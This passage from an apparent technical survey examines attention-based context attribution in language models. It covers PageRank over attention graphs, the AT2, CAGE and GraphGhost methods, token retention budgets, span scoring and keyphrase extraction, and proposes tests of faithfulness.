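This result supports the concern that averaging the attention heads before running PageRank dilutes the useful ones. Taking the maximum over the heads avoids this, but it can't distinguish a useful specialized head from one that attends strongly to an unrelated token. AT2's experiments didn't include maximum pooling, so it's unclear how often this happens.

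There is also no obvious set of layers to choose. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were mostly in the middle layers, but those for Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 were spread more evenly over the network.

A graph could use AT2's learned coefficients directly to weight the attention matrices. If the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1, the weighted average has rows that sum to 1, so it can replace the plain average in the PageRank equation. If the walk restarts at the answer, its first step then ranks the sources exactly as the coefficients alone would (own derivation). AT2 doesn't require nonnegative coefficients, so one would have to add that constraint. The coefficients may also be unsuitable for later steps, because AT2 learns them from attention between the answer and the context, and a head that retrieves facts for the answer may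 do something quite different when one context token attends to another.

### Following influence through written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing often uses a fact from the prompt in an intermediate step, then relies on that step for its final answer. When ContextCite scores one sentence of an answer, it leaves the earlier sentences in place. If the model has already written "Sam has 12 apples", deleting the part of the prompt it used to calculate the 12 may hardly affect the next sentence. A low score then means the next sentence doesn't depend directly on that part of the prompt, even though the reasoning as a whole does.

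*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, which also accounts for indirect influence. Its graph links each generated sentence to all earlier sentences in the prompt and the answer. An existing attribution method supplies the link weights. CAGE sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest so that, for each generated sentence, the weights of its links to earlier sentences sum to 1.

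Suppose a model reads sentences s₁ and s₂, writes an intermediate step r and then a final answer f. Step r gets 0.9 of its influence from s₁ and 0.1 from s₂, while f gets 0.7 from r and 0.3 from s₂. Direct attribution ignores r's influence on f, so s₂ gets all the credit. CAGE passes r's share back to the prompt, so s₁ gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and s₂ gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, which reverses the ranking (own example).

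With the link weights in a matrix A, whose rows for prompt sentences contain only zeros, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because every link leads to an earlier sentence. It describes a random walk that starts at the answer, moves backwards and stops when it reaches the prompt. This is close to personalized PageRank without damping, except that the walk can't continue from one prompt sentence to another. The first token therefore can't trap the walk, although it can still get too much weight from the direct links (own derivation). Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single answer token that, read literally, stops after two steps. Only the matrix formula guarantees that the prompt's shares sum to 1.

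They tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the three datasets, the models had to repeat some of the facts in a list, solve multi-step maths problems, and answer questions that require several facts from a longer text. In the deletion test, they replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence markers, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotted the probability of the original output. A smaller area under this curve is better. They used two versions of this measure, and CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons. The average improvements in their three sets of results were 11%, 11% and 16%.

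The size of the improvement depended on where the links came from. The table gives the area under the curve for the simpler measure, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset (own calculation). The last three methods change sentences and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

| Source of the links | Direct attribution | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.283 |
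| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Context length probing | 0.223 | 0.213 |
| ReAGent | 0.256 | 0.208 |
| Sentence perturbation | 0.252 | 0.208 |

Propagation helped every method, but for the attention-based version the choice of links mattered more. Even with CAGE, attention multiplied by integrated gradients did worse than any of the last three methods did without it. Part of the gap may arise because context length probing and sentence perturbation use the same end-of-sequence markers as the deletion test. That overlap can't explain the whole gap, because ReAGent replaces text with plausible alternatives and still did as well as sentence perturbation when combined with CAGE.

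No version used attention weights alone, so the results don't show that propagation would help a pure attention graph. The benefit of propagation may also depend less on scaling the weights than Walker and Ewetz conclude. They report that CAGE is consistently less faithful without scaling, but in one of their checks, on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B, the attention-based version did slightly better without it (0.346 against 0.351, where lower is better).

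The average gain of up to 40% that Walker and Ewetz emphasise comes from a different measure. For the maths problems, they inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompt and counted how many of the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution, meaning between 0.5 and 1.5 times what each would get if the original sentences split all of it equally.

This measure rewards spreading the scores, even over irrelevant sentences. In Walker and Ewetz's example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate. If every sentence got the same score, each relevant one would receive at least half of its expected share, so a method with no information about the model would achieve perfect coverage (own calculation). The measure also assumes that the model uses every sentence a person would need, so it tests plausibility. The deletion results are better evidence.

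### PageRank on a traced graph

In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) applied PageRank to language models, but they derived the links from transcoders instead of attention. They trained these networks to replace part of each layer and represent its processing with a small number of active features, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's choice of a token. Starting from the final answer token, they traced the earlier tokens that contributed to it, then the tokens that contributed to those, until they reached the question.

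The PageRank analysis merged the graphs for many questions and added up the link weights. Each node is a type of token at a particular layer, such as "the" at layer 27. The analysis also reversed the links at the output layer before the walk. The resulting ranking covers a whole dataset, so it can't identify which words in a prompt led to its answer.

Most of the top nodes are function words, punctuation or digits. For Qwen3-0.6B on ARC, a set of science questions, 14 of the top 20 nodes are "the" or "a" at various layers, and the other six are also function words or punctuation. Such tokens may be useful to the model, since a full stop can collect information from the sentence before it. But they occur in almost every question, so summing weights over a dataset favours them even if each occurrence contributes little.

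Dai and colleagues tested the ranking by muting nodes, which means setting the model's values for a token at a given layer to zero. A second language model judged whether the answer had changed. Muting one of the top ten nodes changed the answer in 58% of cases on average for Qwen3-0.6B, 46% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 28% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the next ten nodes, the figures were 38%, 34% and 25%.

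The decline from the first ten to the next ten suggests that the order contains some information. But the comparison includes no random nodes and no nodes matched for frequency and layer. Muting a token as common as "the" disturbs many positions at once, so it could change an answer regardless of the node's rank. In individual cases, muting "the" at layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese, and muting it at layer 27 sent it into a loop. These failures show that the model needs those values to write normally, not that its answer depended on information in the word "the".

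In a test closer to context attribution, Dai and colleagues kept only the tokens their tracing selected and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Their selection preserved the answer more often than random tokens or tokens chosen by attention, and on maths problems attention did about as badly as random choice. But the attention baseline was weak, because it used only the last layer, where the content of different tokens is already mixed, and averaged over its heads. Dai and colleagues also don't describe using PageRank to choose the tokens, so the result is evidence for tracing, not for centrality.

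### What a direct test would require

None of these four papers compares PageRank on a decoder's attention weights with ablations of the context. Such a comparison would take fairly little work, because ContextCite already provides the procedure and AT2 provides the strongest attention-based method to compare against. It should include at least one model on which average attention works well and one on which it fails, such as the Llama and Phi models in those experiments.

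For each sentence of an answer, the test would rank the context sentences with several methods, delete the top-ranked ones and measure how much the answer sentence's log-probability falls. It would also compute the LDS on new random ablations. Every method should remove the same number of tokens, not the same number of sentences. Summed token scores favour long sentences, and deleting a long sentence removes more text, so a method could otherwise score better just by preferring long sentences. Chat markers and the question should stay in place for all methods.

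The comparison would need baselines that separate the possible reasons for a good score.

| Ranking | What PageRank must beat it to show |
|---|---|
| Random order | That the ranking contains any useful information |
| Average PageRank at the same position in unrelated prompts | That the ranking depends on more than position |
| Incoming attention from the whole text | That the walk or its restarts add something to counting attention |
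| Average attention from the answer | That steps after the first help |
| Learned head weights, without a walk | That PageRank is better than choosing the right heads |

The last comparison should also include a walk on the matrix with learned head weights. If this walk beats the same weights without a walk, propagation adds something that choosing the heads doesn't. If PageRank beats average attention but the learned weights beat both, improving the choice of heads would make more sense than tuning α.

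Reordering the context would provide a second check on whether the ranking depends on position. In a set of separate documents, the one with the answer could come first, in the middle or last. If the ranking is based on content, that document's tokens should keep similar ranks wherever it is placed. The ablations have to be repeated for each order, because the model's reliance on the document may change too.

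The test should replace facts as well as delete them. Changing "founded in 1987" to "founded in 1992" keeps the sentence natural and almost the same length, which avoids some of the problems of masked text. If the model's answer changes to 1992, the model relied on the date in the text, and a faithful ranking should place the date's tokens near the top.

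## How many tokens to keep and how to form spans

Whether a date's tokens are near the top of a ranking depends on where the top ends. PageRank gives every token a score but no cut-off, so one has to choose the retention budget separately. There are four obvious rules:

- A fixed count keeps the k highest-scoring tokens.
- A fixed share keeps a set percentage of all tokens.
- A cumulative share keeps tokens from the top until their scores add up to a set part of the total.
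- A gap rule sorts the scores and cuts where the drop from one to the next is largest.

### Four rules on one list

Suppose the input is "The committee did not approve the new budget on Friday", and its ten words have these invented scores:

| | approve | not | budget | committee | Friday | new | did | the (new) | the (committee) | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
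| Running total | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The next table shows the results of applying the four rules to this list. The last column shows the results after adding an opening marker that takes half of the total score, which halves every other score.

| Rule | Words kept | Kept after adding the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens | approve, not, budget, committee, Friday | marker, approve, not, budget, committee |
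| 20% of the tokens | approve, not | marker, approve |
| 80% of the score | approve, not, budget, committee, Friday, new | marker, approve, not, budget |
| Largest gap | approve, not, budget | marker |

The rules select between two and six words from the same ranking. When the marker is included, the fixed count and the fixed share each keep one fewer word, the cumulative rule keeps half as many, and the gap rule keeps none. Anyone using the cumulative or gap rule should therefore remove known sinks and rescale the scores first. In a decoder head that spreads its attention evenly, the gap rule always keeps only the first token, because at α = 0.85 the second token scores 85% less than the first.

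Restarts also interfere with the cumulative rule. If they are uniform, each of n tokens scores at least (1 − α)/n, so the discarded tokens always hold part of the total. To capture a share c of the score, the rule has to keep at least

1 − (1 − c)/(1 − α)

of all tokens (own derivation). At α = 0.85, a target of 90% keeps at least a third of the text, even if all the attention goes to one token. At α = 0.75 the minimum is 60%, and from α = 0.9 upwards there is none. Changing α can therefore change the size of the selection a great deal even if the order of the tokens stays the same.

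A simpler problem with keeping a fixed number of tokens is that the share kept depends on the text's length. Thirty tokens are 30% of a 100-token text but 2% of a 1,500-token one, so a random choice of 30 would include any particular token 30% of the time in the first and 2% in the second.

A fixed share avoids this but does not adjust to how much evidence the answer needs. A date may take up four tokens in a text of any length, and keeping 20% of 1,500 tokens would keep 296 other tokens as well.

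*TextRank* (Mihalcea and Tarau, 2004) applied PageRank to a graph of words that occur near each other. Mihalcea and Tarau note that systems usually extract a fixed 5 to 20 keywords, but they kept a third of the words in the graph so that the number would grow with the text. Their graph contained only nouns and adjectives from abstracts of 50 to 350 words, and a third of all the tokens in a long prompt would be far too many to read as an explanation.

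### Thirty tokens at any length

*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) selects a fixed number of tokens using a language model's attention. The method is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, in Llama-2-7B. Part of the training teaches the model to write a relevant fact after reading a question, and mistakes on some of the fact's tokens count for more in the training loss.

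Hu and colleagues chose these tokens in two ways. A language tool marked named entities, such as people and places. For the rest, they ran the question and the fact through the model, combined its attention matrices by taking the maximum, and ranked the tokens with the PageRank function in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The top 30 tokens got a loss weight of 1.1 instead of 1. They don't specify the damping factor, the direction of the links, or whether they took the maximum over heads only or over layers too.

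The "attention spans" are sets of separate tokens, and no step joins neighbours. The method keeps 30 tokens from every input, whatever its length up to the limit of 1,500 tokens. If all 30 count towards the loss, the average weight rises from 1 to 1.03 in a 100-token input but only to 1.002 in a 1,500-token input (own calculation).

It is also unclear which tokens the method selects. The text describes weighting the fact, but the printed algorithm keeps a token only if its index is smaller than the length of the prompt that contains just the question. The question comes first in the input, so this test appears to keep question tokens and reject the fact. The inequality may simply be the wrong way round in print. (The algorithm also passes the question to PageRank, where it should presumably pass the graph.)

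Even if the test were reversed, there would be another problem, because the algorithm takes the top 30 tokens before applying it. If the links run from each token to the tokens it attends to, PageRank on a decoder favours early positions, which is where the question is. Under uniform attention, the top 30 would be the first 30 tokens. If the question prompt had at least 30 tokens, no token of the fact would then get extra weight (own inference). Filtering before taking the top 30 would guarantee 30 tokens from any fact with at least that many.

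### What the correlations show

To check their choice of tokens, Hu and colleagues took 300 questions, each with a fact, a right answer and a hallucinated answer. They counted a case as a hallucination if Llama-2-7B gave the hallucinated answer a higher probability than the right one. They then averaged the model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, over the tokens of the fact and correlated this average with whether the model hallucinated.

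| Average entropy over the fact | Spearman correlation with hallucination |
|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 0.2088 |
| Extra weight on entities | 0.2109 |
| Extra weight on entities and attention-based tokens | 0.2129 |

Each correlation has a p-value below 0.01, which is evidence that it differs from zero but not evidence that the correlations differ from each other. With 300 cases, the standard error of a single correlation of this size is about 0.055, or 27 times the 0.0020 that the attention-based tokens add to the correlation.

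That comparison is too strict, though, because all three averages use the same cases and nearly the same numbers. The gain should be compared with the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the averages agree more closely. If two of them correlate at 0.999, that standard error is about 0.0025 and the gain is indistinguishable from noise. If they correlate at 0.9999, it is about 0.0008 and chance becomes a less likely explanation (own estimates). Resampling the 300 cases would settle this, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

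Even a real difference of this size would have little practical value. Squaring the correlations suggests that the averages account for 4.4% of the variation in ranks without extra weights and 4.5% with both kinds. The effect is small partly because of the design. If the weight is 1.1 here too and the selected tokens make up 30% of the fact, their share of the average rises only to 32% (own calculation). Comparing the average entropy of the selected tokens with that of the rest would have tested the selection much better.

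The training results don't isolate the effect of the attention-based tokens either. No version uses them without the entities or replaces them with random tokens. The closest comparison adds them to a version that already weights entities and labels each one with its type. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the share of questions on which the model preferred the best answer rose from 51.29% to 51.65%, a gain of three questions. Hu and colleagues reported the best score reached on the test questions at any point in training. Adding the tokens may also have doubled the weight of a whole loss term, which appears twice in the printed formula. A version that weighted the entities without type labels or attention-based tokens scored higher than both, at 52.26%.

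A clear improvement would still have been evidence only about training, because emphasising certain tokens can help a model learn even if its earlier outputs didn't depend on them.

### Joining tokens into spans

Separate tokens are hard to interpret, especially since models often split a word into several, so the first step is to rejoin the pieces of each word. The simplest way to form longer spans is then to join selected words that are next to each other, as Mihalcea and Tarau did with "Matlab" and "code" to get "Matlab code". In the committee example, the six words kept by the 80% rule become "committee", "not approve", "new budget" and "Friday".

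Allowing a gap of one word between selected words makes the spans easier to read but also longer. Here it joins everything from "committee" to "Friday", so six selected words become a single span of nine. The budget should therefore apply to the number of words after joining.

Selected tokens can also be adjacent by chance. A random selection of 30 tokens contains on average 8.7 adjacent pairs in a 100-token text and 0.6 in a 1,500-token text (own calculation). Phrases in a selection from a short text are therefore not evidence that the ranking has found meaningful units.

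Another approach groups tokens by the links between them. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) uses the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with dense links inside and sparse links between them. Minimizing only the links cut between groups would put every token in one group unless the number of groups were fixed. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) applies the same algorithm, joins only neighbouring tokens from the same group, and scores a pair of spans by the mean score of its token pairs. "Not" and "approve" could then form a span because they interact strongly, even if "not" alone ranked too low to be selected.

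### Sum, mean or maximum

Alternatively, one can start with units such as sentences or noun phrases and combine the scores of their tokens. The three usual ways of combining them give the following scores in the committee example.

| Phrase | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not approve | 0.53 | 0.177 | 0.27 |
| the new budget | 0.26 | 0.087 | 0.16 |
| the committee | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.08 |
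| Friday | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.07 |

The mean ranks "Friday" above "the committee", but only because "the" lowers the average. Without the article, "committee" scores 0.08 and ranks above "Friday" again. A ranking by mean therefore depends on where each phrase begins and ends.

All three measures depend on sentence length even when the scores are random. A 40-token sentence would have on average four times the sum of a 10-token sentence and be four times as likely to contain the highest-scoring token in the text. The mean has the same expected value for both, but if the scores are independent, its standard deviation is twice as large for the shorter sentence, so short spans tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. One could correct any of the measures by comparing each span with random runs of the same length from the same text.

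In an example from Florescu and Caragea (2017), *A New Scheme for Scoring Phrases in Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction*, PageRank on a research paper's word graph scored "matrix" 0.047, "factorization" 0.042 and "model" 0.054. Summing these scores ranked "matrix factorization model" (0.143) above "matrix factorization" (0.089), although the shorter phrase was an author-listed keyphrase. Using the harmonic mean instead narrowed the gap to 0.047 against 0.044. Multiplying that mean by the number of times each phrase occurred put the shorter phrase first, with a score of 0.132.

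On 1,350 papers from a web conference, replacing the sum with the harmonic mean raised the F1 score of the top five phrases from 0.097 to 0.138 with the same ranking method. Including frequency raised it to 0.166, but frequency alone reached 0.133. Frequency is a questionable factor for measuring reliance, because it triples the score of a fact that occurs three times, even though each mention may be redundant.

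### Keyphrases from attention

Several methods use attention weights to extract keyphrases, the phrases that best describe a document's topics. In *AttentionRank* (Ding and Luo, 2021), the main part of a noun phrase's score is the total attention its words receive in BERT across all sentences containing the phrase. If every word attended equally to all words in its sentence, each word would receive a total of 1, and this part of the score would equal the phrase's length times its frequency (own derivation). The paper's comparison doesn't include that product, which would be a useful control.

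Frequency probably explains some of the method's success. Ding and Luo suggest that adding up attention over a document implicitly counts repetitions. On long scientific papers, the method's top ten phrases had an F1 score of 15.1%, against 12.0% for the best competing method in the main comparison. It did best there using only incoming attention, without the second part of the score, which compares each phrase's vectors with the document's.

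SAMRank (Kang and Shin, 2023) scores a phrase by the attention it receives in a single head. López, Tang and Shimada (2024) point out in *Attention-Seeker* that someone has to choose this head from potentially thousands, usually without the labels needed to choose well. They instead weight every head of Llama 3 8B by how much attention it gives to noun phrases. They report the best results on three of four datasets, but they still add up token scores, so the bias towards long phrases remains.

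These results measure agreement with phrases that people chose, not reliance, because the model reads a document but produces no answer to explain. If someone asked the model when the committee voted, its answer should depend on "Friday", but the document's keyphrases would not change. Keeping only noun phrases also excludes "did not approve", which scores highest in the example on all three measures.

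*Learning to Explain* (2026) uses human judgement even more directly, by training a small network to turn BERT's attention to and from the CLS token into token scores that match the passages people marked as evidence. The scores are therefore trained to be plausible to people rather than faithful to the model.

### Curves and stability

Since no single budget suits every text, tests should report scores as a curve across budgets. Even in keyphrase extraction, which of two methods scores higher can depend on the cut-off. On a set of short abstracts, Ding and Luo scored slightly below the rival method SIFRank for the top 5 and top 10 phrases but slightly above it for the top 15. The curve should also include smaller budgets than the 10% to 90% that *PR-XAI* masked and that Kim and Park removed from the cache.

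Repeatedly doubling the budget from 1 token to 1,024 gives eleven selection sizes. At each size, one would measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with random selections of the same size as a baseline. One could also use the curve to set a budget for an individual answer, by taking the smallest selection that keeps the answer's probability within a chosen margin of the original. This rule depends on the model's output, whereas the four rules above depend only on the number or distribution of scores.

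The selection's stability takes less computation to check, because it requires only new PageRank calculations on stored attention matrices. One could vary α between 0.5 and 0.95, combine the heads by mean and by maximum, and count how many selected tokens stay the same. This count should also be compared with chance. Two random selections of 30 tokens share 9 on average in a text of 100 tokens and 0.6 in a text of 1,500, so an overlap of 15 is about 1.7 times the chance level in the shorter text and 25 times in the longer one.

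A low overlap means that the selection of many tokens depends on the analyst's settings. A high overlap is harder to interpret, because the positional bias of a causal mask can lead to the same tokens ranking highly at every α. If only some tokens are selected under every setting, they are the natural ones to ablate first.
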